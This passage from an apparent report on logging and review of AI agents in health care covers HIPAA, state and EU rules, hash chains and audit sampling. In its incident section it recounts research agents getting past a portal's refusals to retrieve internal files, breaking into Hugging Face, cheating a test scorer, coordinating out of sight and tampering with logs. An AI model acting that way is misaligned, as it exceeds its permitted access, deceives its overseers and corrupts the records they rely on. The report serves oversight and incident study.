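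Few patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases than the rest. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People have since quoted the 90% as the program's error rate. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

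The 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage leave almost as much uncertainty. Insurers reversed about 9% of all denials, but nearly nine in ten denials were never appealed. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials would narrow that range, but reviewers would need the records of those cases.

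KFF noted that an insurer may also reverse a denial because the original request lacked information, rather than because the insurer made a mistake. If Mr Doyle appealed with the clinic's session dates and won, his case would count against the insurer in the overturn rate, even though the practice's agent was at fault.

### What care coordination adds

Prior authorisation at least produces a request and a reply. Care coordination involves more parties, can last weeks, and often fails because someone didn't act. Mr Doyle's care depends on the practice, the physiotherapy clinic, the insurer, the imaging centre and the radiologist who reads the scan. If a course of care has seven handovers and each works 98% of the time, about 13% of patients will have at least one failure, assuming failures are independent.

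Agents already do some of this work. Luma Health (2026) sells agents that call or text patients before and after procedures such as colonoscopies, answer routine questions and pass clinical ones to a nurse. In its own figures from two customers, the company reports that 95% of patients who received a message or call responded, and that half the patients at one hospital were ready for their procedure without a phone call from staff.

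The 95% also excludes anyone the agent failed to contact. Suppose 400 patients need preparation for a procedure, but a fault drops 20 of them from the agent's list. The agent contacts the other 380, and 361 respond. The response rate is still 95%, but 39 patients have not responded, and the log has no record of 20 of them.

If nobody makes a follow-up call, the log has no entry for it, and protecting the log from changes won't reveal the omission. The record therefore has to list what was due as well as what was done. Each item due needs a patient, a task, a deadline, a responsible person or agent, and the evidence that will show the task is finished. The evidence has to be specified because "text sent" doesn't mean that the patient read the text. Software can then compare the list with the log each day and report whatever is missing.

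### A due list for Mr Doyle

When the insurer refused the scan on 5 March, Ms Reyes asked the physiotherapy clinic for the session dates. Suppose the clinic never replies. The practice's log would end with her request, marked "awaiting a reply", and nothing later would draw attention to it. A due list would look like this on 20 March:

| Due | Task | Responsible | Evidence that it is finished | Position on 20 March |
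|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Tell Mr Doyle about the refusal | Texting agent | His reply, or a completed call | Finished on 6 March |
| 10 March | Get the session dates | Ms Reyes | The dates in his chart | Ten days overdue |
| 28 March | Send a new request | Ms Reyes | The insurer's receipt | Waiting for the session dates |

The 28 March deadline comes from the insurer's other criterion, an examination in the past 30 days. Dr Keane examined Mr Doyle on 26 February. If the practice waits until April, the session dates will no longer be enough, and Mr Doyle will need another appointment before the practice can ask again. No single log entry would show this, because the problem arises only as time passes.

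Ms Reyes phones the clinic, which confirms weekly sessions until 2 March. She sends the new request on 23 March, the insurer approves it, and Mr Doyle has his scan on 2 April. The scan shows a disc pressing on a nerve. Dr Keane asks the practice to phone Mr Doyle by 9 April to check for weakness in his leg.

The practice has a second agent for follow-up calls, which builds its list each morning from the phone numbers in patients' charts. An update from the imaging centre has left Mr Doyle's number blank, so the agent skips him without reporting an error. On 9 April it makes 22 calls and logs them all as successful. The due list has 23 calls for that day, and at 17:00 the software alerts Ms Reyes to the missing one. She finds Mr Doyle's number on a paper form and phones him. He tells her his left foot has started to drag, and Dr Keane sees him the next morning.

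This works only because the call was on the due list. If the calling agent had created the list from the same phone numbers, Mr Doyle would have been missing from both totals, and they would have matched at 22. The software should add the call to the list when Dr Keane enters her instruction in the chart. The practice can check the list against the chart each week, looking for scan results without a follow-up task and tasks without a responsible person.

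Staff also need a way to close tasks that no longer apply. If Mr Doyle had asked the practice not to phone, or had already seen Dr Keane on 8 April, someone should close the task and record the reason and their name. Deleting the task would leave the same gap in the record as forgetting the call.

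## What the law requires, how long records are kept and who may read them

A medical practice in the United States must log activity in the systems that hold its patients' data, but HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, doesn't list what an AI agent's log must contain. Newer rules on prior authorisation mostly bind insurers, and the patient's coverage determines which rules apply. The EU's AI Act sets logging requirements specifically for AI, but they start in December 2027 at the earliest and exclude much of the administrative work that agents do.

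### What HIPAA requires of a log

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic patient data. It applies to health plans, most providers and their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data on their behalf. A vendor that runs the imaging agent and can read Mr Doyle's chart is a business associate, so it must also comply.

The audit-control standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires these organisations to have hardware, software or procedures that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data. The government's online text, eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, does not specify which fields a log must contain. A log showing that the agent opened the physiotherapy letter at 09:14 would probably satisfy the standard, even if it omitted the version of the agent's instructions or the insurer's criteria.

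Organisations must also regularly review records such as audit logs and access reports, under 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D). The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) sets no interval, so each organisation has to choose one and be able to defend it.

The wording on identity is less clear for agents. The access standard covers "persons or software programs", but the next provision requires a unique name or number only for each "user". The practice could argue that the imaging agent isn't a user, but it would still break the rule if two members of staff shared the agent's account.

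The Security Rule also requires organisations to protect patient data from improper alteration, including any patient data in an agent's log. An electronic mechanism for detecting changes is "addressable", which means an organisation must adopt it if reasonable, or document why it isn't and use an equivalent measure where it can. A hash chain would be one way to meet this standard, but the rule doesn't require one.

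### Whether the six-year rule covers logs

HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documents for six years, and specialists disagree about whether these include audit logs. The rule, 164.316 in eCFR's *Policies and procedures and documentation requirements* (2003), covers security policies and a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. The six years run from the document's creation or the date it was last in effect, whichever is later.

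The argument for including logs depends on the word "activity". Schellman, a compliance auditing firm, cites a 2017 newsletter from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA. The newsletter described the main purpose of audit trails as maintaining a record of system activity, but it didn't mention a six-year retention period for logs, or any other.

A narrower reading is that the six-year period covers only what the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. The rule requires software that records activity, but it doesn't clearly require the organisation to keep every entry. On this reading, the practice must keep the report of each log review for six years, but not the thousands of entries the reviewer examined.

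LDM Law's *How Long Must Audit Logs Be Retained* (2023) concludes that HHS hasn't settled how long audit logs must be kept. The firm advises organisations to use their own risk analysis to decide which entries to keep for six years, and to justify deleting any sooner. That advice fits the text of the rule, but it leaves small practices to defend their own decisions when HHS could have set a standard for everyone.

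Keeping at least some of the log for six years has a practical benefit. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation that a parallel requirement in the Privacy Rule uses six years to match the limitation period for civil penalties. A practice that deleted everything after a year could face an allegation in the fifth year and have no records to answer it with.

### The stricter Security Rule is still a proposal

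In January 2025, HHS proposed a much more detailed Security Rule. Organisations would have to record all activity in their relevant systems in real time, including reading, copying, sending and deleting patient data. Each user and each "technology asset" would need its own identifier, which would remove most of the doubt about the imaging agent. Organisations would still set their own policies on how long to keep the records. This suggests that HHS didn't intend a fixed six-year minimum for raw logs, though a proposal is weak evidence of what the existing rule means.

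The proposal is not in force, and HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule applies in the meantime. In July 2026, Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) reported that HHS had moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, though the new date isn't binding.

Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, expects HHS to adopt only parts of the proposal, probably the less controversial ones. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that more than 100 health care organisations, led by CHIME, asked HHS to withdraw the proposal.

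Some vendors describe the proposed standard as law. Medcurity's *HIPAA Audit Log Requirements* says that a "2026 Security Rule update" requires specific log contents and review frequencies. The practice may have good reasons to buy software that meets the proposed standard, but if a vendor calls the standard mandatory, the practice should ask which section of the current regulations requires it.

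However, KFF points out that a proposed federal regulation on health data exchange would drop some certification standards for software developers, including standards on audit reporting and on the sources of AI data.

### Federal rules for prior authorisation

The main federal rule on prior authorisation is CMS-0057-F, which CMS issued in January 2024. It binds Medicare Advantage insurers, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and insurers that sell plans on the federal marketplace. It doesn't bind the practice or cover drugs.

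Since 1 January 2026, these payers have had to give a specific reason for each denial. They must decide standard requests within seven calendar days and urgent ones within 72 hours, though marketplace insurers are exempt from these deadlines. The payers must also publish yearly figures on approvals, denials, appeals and decision times. The first set was due on 31 March 2026.

Starting 1 January 2027, payers must offer an API that supports CMS's electronic workflow, from the first query to the decision. Patients must be able to retrieve information about their requests for at least a year after the last change of status.

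CMS-0057-F doesn't require a payer to record, or tell the provider, which software sorted a request. "Six weeks of treatment not documented" could be a sufficient reason for refusing Mr Doyle's scan, whether a person or software noticed the gap. The published figures also combine all services. An insurer that refused 17.5% of requests with scanned letters and 5% of the others, as in the earlier example, would report a single rate of 7.5%.

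Medicare Advantage insurers must also base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including the medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. According to KFF, CMS has clarified that the insurers can't use an algorithm that ignores those circumstances, and a health care professional must review every denial based on medical necessity.

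These insurers must keep the records of their Medicare business for ten years, and their contracts with providers must give the government a similar right of inspection. The rules don't specify whether those records include an agent's trace. An insurer that kept the denial letter but not the material the reviewer saw would find it hard to show that anyone considered the patient's circumstances.

### State laws on automated denials

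State laws limit what software may decide more strictly than the federal rules do. They apply to insurers and the companies that review requests on their behalf.

| State | Main requirement | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Software may not make an adverse determination, wholly or partly. The insurance commissioner may inspect its use at any time. | Whether software that selects cases for review has partly made the decision |
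| California | A licensed clinician decides medical necessity. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground, and must take account of the patient's own circumstances. Insurers must disclose its use in their written policies and open it to inspection. | Whether moving a request to a slower queue counts as delay |
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as not medically necessary. An automated process may not be the sole basis. | How far the clinician may rely on the software |
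| Arizona, HB 2175 | Since July 2026, a medical director must review each such denial individually and use independent judgement. | How long a review should take, and what would prove that it happened |

None of these provisions specifies which fields an audit log must contain. To prove compliance in Arizona, an insurer would need most of the evidence missing from Cigna's denial letters, such as what the medical director's screen showed and how long the case was open.

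KFF also describes a Utah law that requires disclosure to the public, the state insurance department, providers and each enrollee. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Under the bulletin, insurers are expected to answer regulators' questions about AI systems, including those of outside vendors. Most of the state laws concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a refusal for an incomplete form.

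### Self-insured plans and federal preemption

Many patients don't benefit from these state laws. Most American workers with employer coverage are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays for care from its own funds and often hires an insurer only to run the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it to override state AI rules on claims review too.

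The same request for a scan in Texas would therefore have different protection under different coverage.

| Patient's coverage | Federal deadline for a standard request | Does the Texas law on automated denials apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 7 days | Generally no, because federal Medicare law overrides it |
| Federal marketplace plan | 15 days | Yes |
| Employer plan bought from an insurer | 15 days | Yes |
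| Self-insured employer plan | 15 days | Probably not |

The patient's insurance card may show the same company's name in all four cases. The practice should record the plan type with each request, so that anyone preparing an appeal knows which rules to cite.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor hasn't explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The department accused one large plan administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without assessing each one. The case ended in a settlement that set up a fund for patients, so it didn't produce a general ruling on automated review.

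ERISA's claims regulation may give patients more access to an agent's records than the AI laws do. A patient who appeals can ask for all documents relevant to the claim, free of charge. These include information that the plan considered or generated while making its decision, even if the plan didn't rely on it. An insurer's agent that summarised the physiotherapy letter generated such information, so a patient could argue that the insurer must disclose the summary and perhaps the trace. The regulation predates these agents and doesn't mention them.

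The state laws may be temporary. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force at the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws. Its proposal to Congress would preserve states' general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers, and KFF considers it unclear whether rules on insurers' use of AI would survive. Until Congress or a court decides, insurers have to comply with the state laws.

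### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider, usually its developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change it.

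The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care services, systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale.

A private insurer's software for deciding individual requests isn't clearly on the list, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing. A public insurer's software for the same task could fall under the entry on eligibility. The imaging agent fills in and submits forms, so it would probably be outside the list even if the practice were in Europe.

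The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

Version 00 of Sharif's Agent Audit Trail draft gives the old date, August 2026. More seriously, it wrongly states that Article 12(2) requires logging to conform to recognised standards or common specifications. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included that requirement, but legislators removed it from the final Act. A provider that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply, but it may comply in other ways.

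The draft also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12(1), when it comes from Articles 19 and 26. It treats recording each period of use as a general duty, but the Act requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A vendor's claim to follow Sharif's format is therefore not evidence that its product complies with the Act.

### How brokers keep records

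In the US, SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep some records, such as ledgers, for six years, and others, such as orders and business communications, for three. Brokers must keep the records easily accessible for the first two years.

A broker that stores these records electronically must either use storage that prevents anyone from rewriting or erasing them, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion from which the original can be recreated. HIPAA has no equivalent requirement. If a medical practice had to follow the second option, it would not be allowed to save a corrected physiotherapy letter over the original unless the system kept both.

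Rule 17a-4 applies only to listed types of record. An order that an agent places is on the list, but the agent's intermediate steps may not be.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, which the brokers' self-regulatory body published in December 2025, warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and track their actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used. The report creates no new legal duties, so firms still have to work out which of these records Rule 17a-4 covers.

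### Who may read the log

A full log is a second collection of patient data that the practice has to protect. The imaging agent handles 40 requests a day, or about 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. If the log keeps a questionnaire and two other documents for each request, it will hold 180,000 documents after six years.

HIPAA's minimum necessary standard limits the use and disclosure of patient data to what the purpose requires. It applies to insurance requests and internal audits, but not when one provider sends information to another for treatment. Dr Keane may therefore send Mr Doyle's whole history to a surgeon who will treat him, while the imaging agent should send the insurer only what the request requires.

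HHS published changes to HIPAA's Privacy Rule in November 2026, and organisations have until 19 July 2027 to comply. HHS had considered exempting disclosures for coordinating an individual's care from the minimum necessary standard when the work counts as "health care operations", as insurers' coordination usually does. It dropped the exemption (National Law Review, *HIPAA Privacy Final Rule Changes*) after commenters warned that patients would lose confidence in the privacy of their data (National Law Review, *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). An insurer's care-coordination agent must therefore still limit what it collects and shares.

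The practice can apply the same principle to people who read the log.

| Reader | What they usually need | What they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Reyes | The full record of cases she is handling | Closed cases that nobody has asked about |
| An engineer at the agent's vendor | Times, versions, error messages and the sequence of calls | Names, letters and completed questionnaires |
| An internal auditor | The list of all events, and the contents of a sample | The contents of every other case |
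| The insurer | What the practice submitted, and when | Other insurers' patients, and the agent's working notes |

If the engineer can't reproduce a fault without the letter that caused it, the practice can grant access to that one document for a day and record who approved it. The practice also has to log when anyone reads the log, because that is activity in a system that contains patient data.

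Under HIPAA, Mr Doyle has a right to access his medical and billing records and any other records that the practice uses to make decisions about him. The decision record for his scan would probably qualify if staff used it to handle his case, while a list of logins probably wouldn't. The amended Privacy Rule cuts the time for answering a request from 30 calendar days to 15, with one possible extension of 30 days. The practice must be able to find his entries and separate them from other patients' within that time.

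### Separating the index from the contents

The practice can limit access more easily by splitting the log into an index and a separate store for the contents. The index holds the time, the agent, the type of action, the outcome and a random case number. The store holds the contents, such as the physiotherapy letter and the questionnaire, under the same case number. An auditor can then count submissions, match receipts and look for missing calls without opening anyone's documents.

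The index isn't anonymous. Someone who knows that Mr Doyle was at the practice at 09:10 on 3 March could guess which case is his. A field such as "HIV clinic, appointment cancelled" would reveal a lot about a patient even without a name. The practice should use general labels in the index and still treat it as patient data.

Field-level encryption gives finer control over who can read what. The logging software encrypts the name, the treatment dates and the letter with different keys, and a separate service releases each key only to people whose role requires it. A reviewer could then compare the treatment dates with the insurer's criterion without learning the patient's name. The encryption doesn't protect against somebody who controls the key service, and it slows searches because ordinary search tools can't read encrypted fields.

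If the software encrypts the log's contents before computing the hash chain, an outside auditor can check for changes without being able to read the contents. She still needs the keys to check whether they are accurate.

### How a plain hash can reveal a member number

A hash can't be run backwards, but someone can often find out what produced it by guessing. Suppose the index contains the SHA-256 hash of an insurance member number with nine digits. There are one billion possible numbers. An intruder computes the hash of 000000000, then 000000001, and so on until one matches. The time needed to try them all is:

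`possible numbers ÷ guesses per second`

At ten million guesses a second, that takes 100 seconds. A powerful graphics card would be far quicker. A longer hash would not slow the search, because the intruder tries possible member numbers, not possible hashes. Mr Doyle's patient number at the practice, 20417, has only five digits, so a computer could find it in a hundredth of a second at the same rate.

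This affects the hashed parameters in Sharif's format. If the parameters are only a patient number and a document type, anyone who knows how the software arranges them can try every combination. A long letter is much harder to guess, unless it follows a template where only the name and date change.

Adding a random value to the number before hashing doesn't stop an intruder from guessing the number if the log stores that value beside the hash, because the intruder can include it in each guess. The random value does prevent the intruder from preparing one table of hashes and using it for every patient.

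A keyed hash is safer because it combines the number with a secret key, and an intruder without the key can't test guesses. The same patient always gets the same value, so an auditor can still collect all of one patient's entries. This also means anyone with the index can see that one unnamed patient had 30 events in a month. The practice has to keep the key separate from the log, because a thief who takes both can guess the numbers as before.

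Hashing doesn't take the data outside HIPAA either. HIPAA's standard for removing identifiers doesn't allow a code derived from information about the patient, so a list of hashed member numbers is still protected health information.

### Deleting a record without breaking the chain

Deleting a record from a hash chain normally leaves a mismatch, which looks like tampering. Sharif's draft avoids this by replacing the deleted record with a marker called a tombstone. The marker keeps the original identifier, time and link to the previous record. It also contains the date and reason for the deletion, and the hash of the original record. Because the next record holds that hash, a verifier can follow the chain past the deletion.

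After a deletion, the verifier can't check the hash against the original content. Someone at the practice could replace record 4, where the agent estimated "six weeks", with a marker citing a privacy request, and the chain would still pass. The draft keeps the original record's signature, but that signature covers the deleted content and can't show who created the marker. The practice should require a second person to approve each deletion and add a new signed entry at the end of the chain, recording who approved it and why.

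The marker can also reveal deleted data. If the record's other fields are predictable, an intruder can rebuild the record with each possible patient number, hash each version and look for a match with the stored hash.

It is simpler to keep patient data out of the chain from the start. The practice encrypts each patient's documents with a separate key and includes only the encrypted versions in the hashes. To delete Mr Doyle's documents, it destroys his key. The chain remains valid, and copies of the documents in old backups also become unreadable, provided the practice has destroyed every copy of the key, including any in the backups.

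HIPAA doesn't give patients a general right to have records deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does, with exceptions for records that another law requires an organisation to keep. A US practice will therefore mostly use these methods when a retention period ends.

### How long to keep each part

Keeping logs for a long time helps to uncover slow or hidden misuse. HIPAA Journal describes two cases in which routine log audits revealed that employees had improperly viewed patients' records for more than 12 months. A six-month log would have shown less than half of that activity. Disputes can take even longer. The nH Predict lawsuit may not reach trial until more than five years after the patient's injury.

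Early deletion reduces what a thief can steal. In its proposal, HHS cites an industry estimate that a data breach costs $183 for each record that identifies a person. If the practice counted each imaging request as one record, a breach of six years' contents would cost about $11 million, compared with $1.8 million for one year's. The comparison is rough because a small practice's costs may differ from the average and the same patients' charts are at risk anyway. Still, the difference shows why the practice shouldn't keep everything for six years by default.

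The practice can keep different parts of the log for different periods. The insurer's criteria and the agent's standing instructions contain no patient data, so the practice can keep every version with almost no risk to privacy. There is reason to keep the agent's working text for less time, because it may repeat large parts of a chart and loses much of its value once the case is closed.

| Part of the log | Suggested period | Reason |
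|---|---|---|
| Index entries | Six years | Covers HIPAA's penalty period and avoids the dispute over logs |
| Insurer's criteria, instructions and software versions | At least as long as any decision that used them | Contain no patient data |
| Decision records, with the documents submitted | Six years, or ten for Medicare Advantage patients | Support late disputes and government inspections |
| The agent's working text and duplicate documents | One year after the decision or the end of any appeal | Hold the most patient data for the least lasting value |

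These periods are a starting point rather than legal minimums, and state law or a contract with an insurer may require longer ones. If a patient threatens to sue, the practice must suspend deletion of anything relevant, because a court can penalise a party that destroys evidence. Otherwise, software should delete records on schedule, because if staff chose which ones to delete, an investigator would have reason to ask why Mr Doyle's were deleted and those of patients seen on the same day were kept.

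## Reviewing the records and investigating incidents

Keeping Mr Doyle's records for six years won't help him if nobody reads them until he complains. An organisation can have software alert staff to certain events as they happen, have a person check a sample of finished cases, or investigate after something goes wrong. Each method finds problems the others miss.

### Alerts, sampling and investigation

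| Method | Example at the practice | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alert | The gateway messages Ms Reyes when a questionnaire contains an estimate | Every logged case that fits a rule, within minutes | Problems for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Routine sampling | She compares ten finished questionnaires a week with the charts | Common errors, including unexpected ones | Rare errors, and actions missing from the log |
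| Investigation | She traces Mr Doyle's refusal to a line in the agent's instructions | The cause, and other cases that share it | Problems that nobody has noticed, and facts that nobody recorded |

Suppose that on 17 February the practice introduced version 12 of the agent's instructions, which allowed the estimate in Mr Doyle's request. By 5 March the agent has submitted 520 requests under that version, and a search of the log finds 26 that contain an estimate. Ms Reyes checks the dates with the clinics and finds that nine of the estimates were wrong. The insurer has already approved four of those nine requests.

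If the practice had sampled only 2% of the 520 requests, it would have had about a 17% chance of picking at least one of the nine. An alert would have caught all 26 on the day, but only if somebody had foreseen that estimates would cause trouble. The search was possible because each record included the version of the instructions.

### The Medicare statistics portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI research agent reached non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The government didn't find out until September. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, and almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

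OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published figures, but when it had trouble finding them, it got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. According to the Cyprus Mail, Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the site held only aggregated data.

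The table follows the timeline that Information Age compiled from the tabled documents. All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
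| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline at 6 p.m. | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

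Other reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in San Francisco. Organisations comparing logs need to record the time zone, or they may look for the same event on different days.

OpenAI had records of the run but took up to 54 days to find the breach in them. It started looking only after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review.

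Services Australia did not detect the breach on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had refused some of the agent's requests before it found a way around the blocks. A run of refusals followed by a success could trigger an alert, if the portal logged it. The agency did have logs, which its staff searched in September to check OpenAI's account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Faster review at OpenAI would not have fixed this weakness, since a hostile intruder wouldn't have sent an email.

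OpenAI also waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach to notify the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its notification email then went unread for more than 35 hours. The portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach, and anyone else who found the same weakness could have exploited that weakness during that time.

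The notice was inaccurate despite the delay. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials", but the company's statement of 28 September said that the model had retrieved credentials. A briefing for the minister on 18 September had already repeated the email's claim and broadened it, saying there was no evidence that "data" had been accessed, even though the email had described the model reading parts of internal files.

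The government's early reassurance about other sites was also too strong. Marles said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that agents had tried and failed to get past access controls at one of those sites and had received operational logs from another.

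### What the Hugging Face records revealed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a message board they had improvised. On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, summarised in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

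The records allowed them to reconstruct much of what the agents did. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had solved. Most of the agents already had the answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the extra work did not help them.

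The order of messages and actions in a log can be stronger evidence of why an agent acted than its stated reasoning alone. In one episode, an agent wrote that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. This sequence suggests that the post changed what the first agent did.

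But OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. An alert about unusual use of credentials led staff to the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Unlike the outside organisation in the Australian case, Hugging Face noticed the problem first.

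The records also had weaknesses. When staff rebuilt the affected software after the outage, they cleared the message board. OpenAI could still date the first message to 12 May, but an organisation should copy a system's contents before repairing it. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, 7% of the transcripts that METR examined were faked. Reviewers therefore need a second record to check transcripts against, as in the earlier tests of coding agents' logs.

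OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered roughly the week of the attack and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the period they studied but doesn't show what happened outside it.

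Other researchers found one such episode without OpenAI's logs. Agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers, and the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their findings.

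According to The Decoder, METR has since said that an investigation should establish which models were involved, the conditions, the safeguards in force, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to give people the basic facts. A medical practice could likewise identify the affected patients on the first day and investigate later why the agent failed.

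### What a random sample can prove

Suppose a billing company's agent handles 10,000 requests a month, and reviewers check 300 at random and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

`0.99^300 ≈ 0.05, or 5%`

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample with no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. A 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong requests every month.

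This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the cases they check. If they catch only 30%, as the reviewer did in the earlier example with planted errors, a clean sample shows only that the true error rate is below about 3.3%, or 330 wrong requests a month. The sample must also come from a complete list, because reviewers can't select requests that are missing from the log.

Now suppose 50 of the month's requests are wrong because of one fault, and the company reviews 2% of all cases. The chance of finding at least one of them is:

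`1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%`

| Share of cases reviewed | Chance of finding at least one of 50 bad cases | Bad cases found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 0.5 |
| 2% | 64% | 1 |
| 5% | 92% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 99% | 5 |

Sampling can reveal a fault, but it doesn't identify most of the affected patients. When a reviewer finds one bad case, somebody has to search the whole log for others with the same cause. If the fault continues at the same rate, reviewing 2% for three months gives about a 95% chance of finding it, but by then it will have affected 150 patients.

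### Checking some cases more often

Random sampling gives a routine follow-up scan the same chance of review as a suspected nerve compression. The company could instead review more of the cases where an error would do the most harm. In this invented example, it divides 200 reviews among four groups. A request that fits more than one group goes into the first that applies.

| Group | Requests | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
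|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 300 | 60 | 3 | 15 |
| Refused by the insurer | 800 | 60 | 6 | 80 |
| Over $1,000 | 900 | 40 | 2 | 45 |
| All others | 8,000 | 40 | 1 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 12 | 340 |

The reviewers found errors in 12 of 200 cases, or 6%, but the estimated rate for all requests is 3.4%. The 6% figure is too high because the company deliberately sampled more heavily from groups of requests where errors were more likely. To estimate the overall rate, it has to multiply each group's error rate by that group's share of all requests and add the results.

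The estimate for the last group is very uncertain, because one error in 40 cases is compatible with about 5 to 1,050 errors among the 8,000 requests. Cutting that group's reviews further would free up time for urgent cases, but the company would then know almost nothing about most of its work. It also needs to check some approved requests, since patients and providers have little reason to complain about those.

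Software should select cases for review at random within each group after the agent has finished them. If staff chose the cases, they might avoid long charts. An agent that could tell which cases were due for review might handle them differently.

### Reducing review as an agent earns trust

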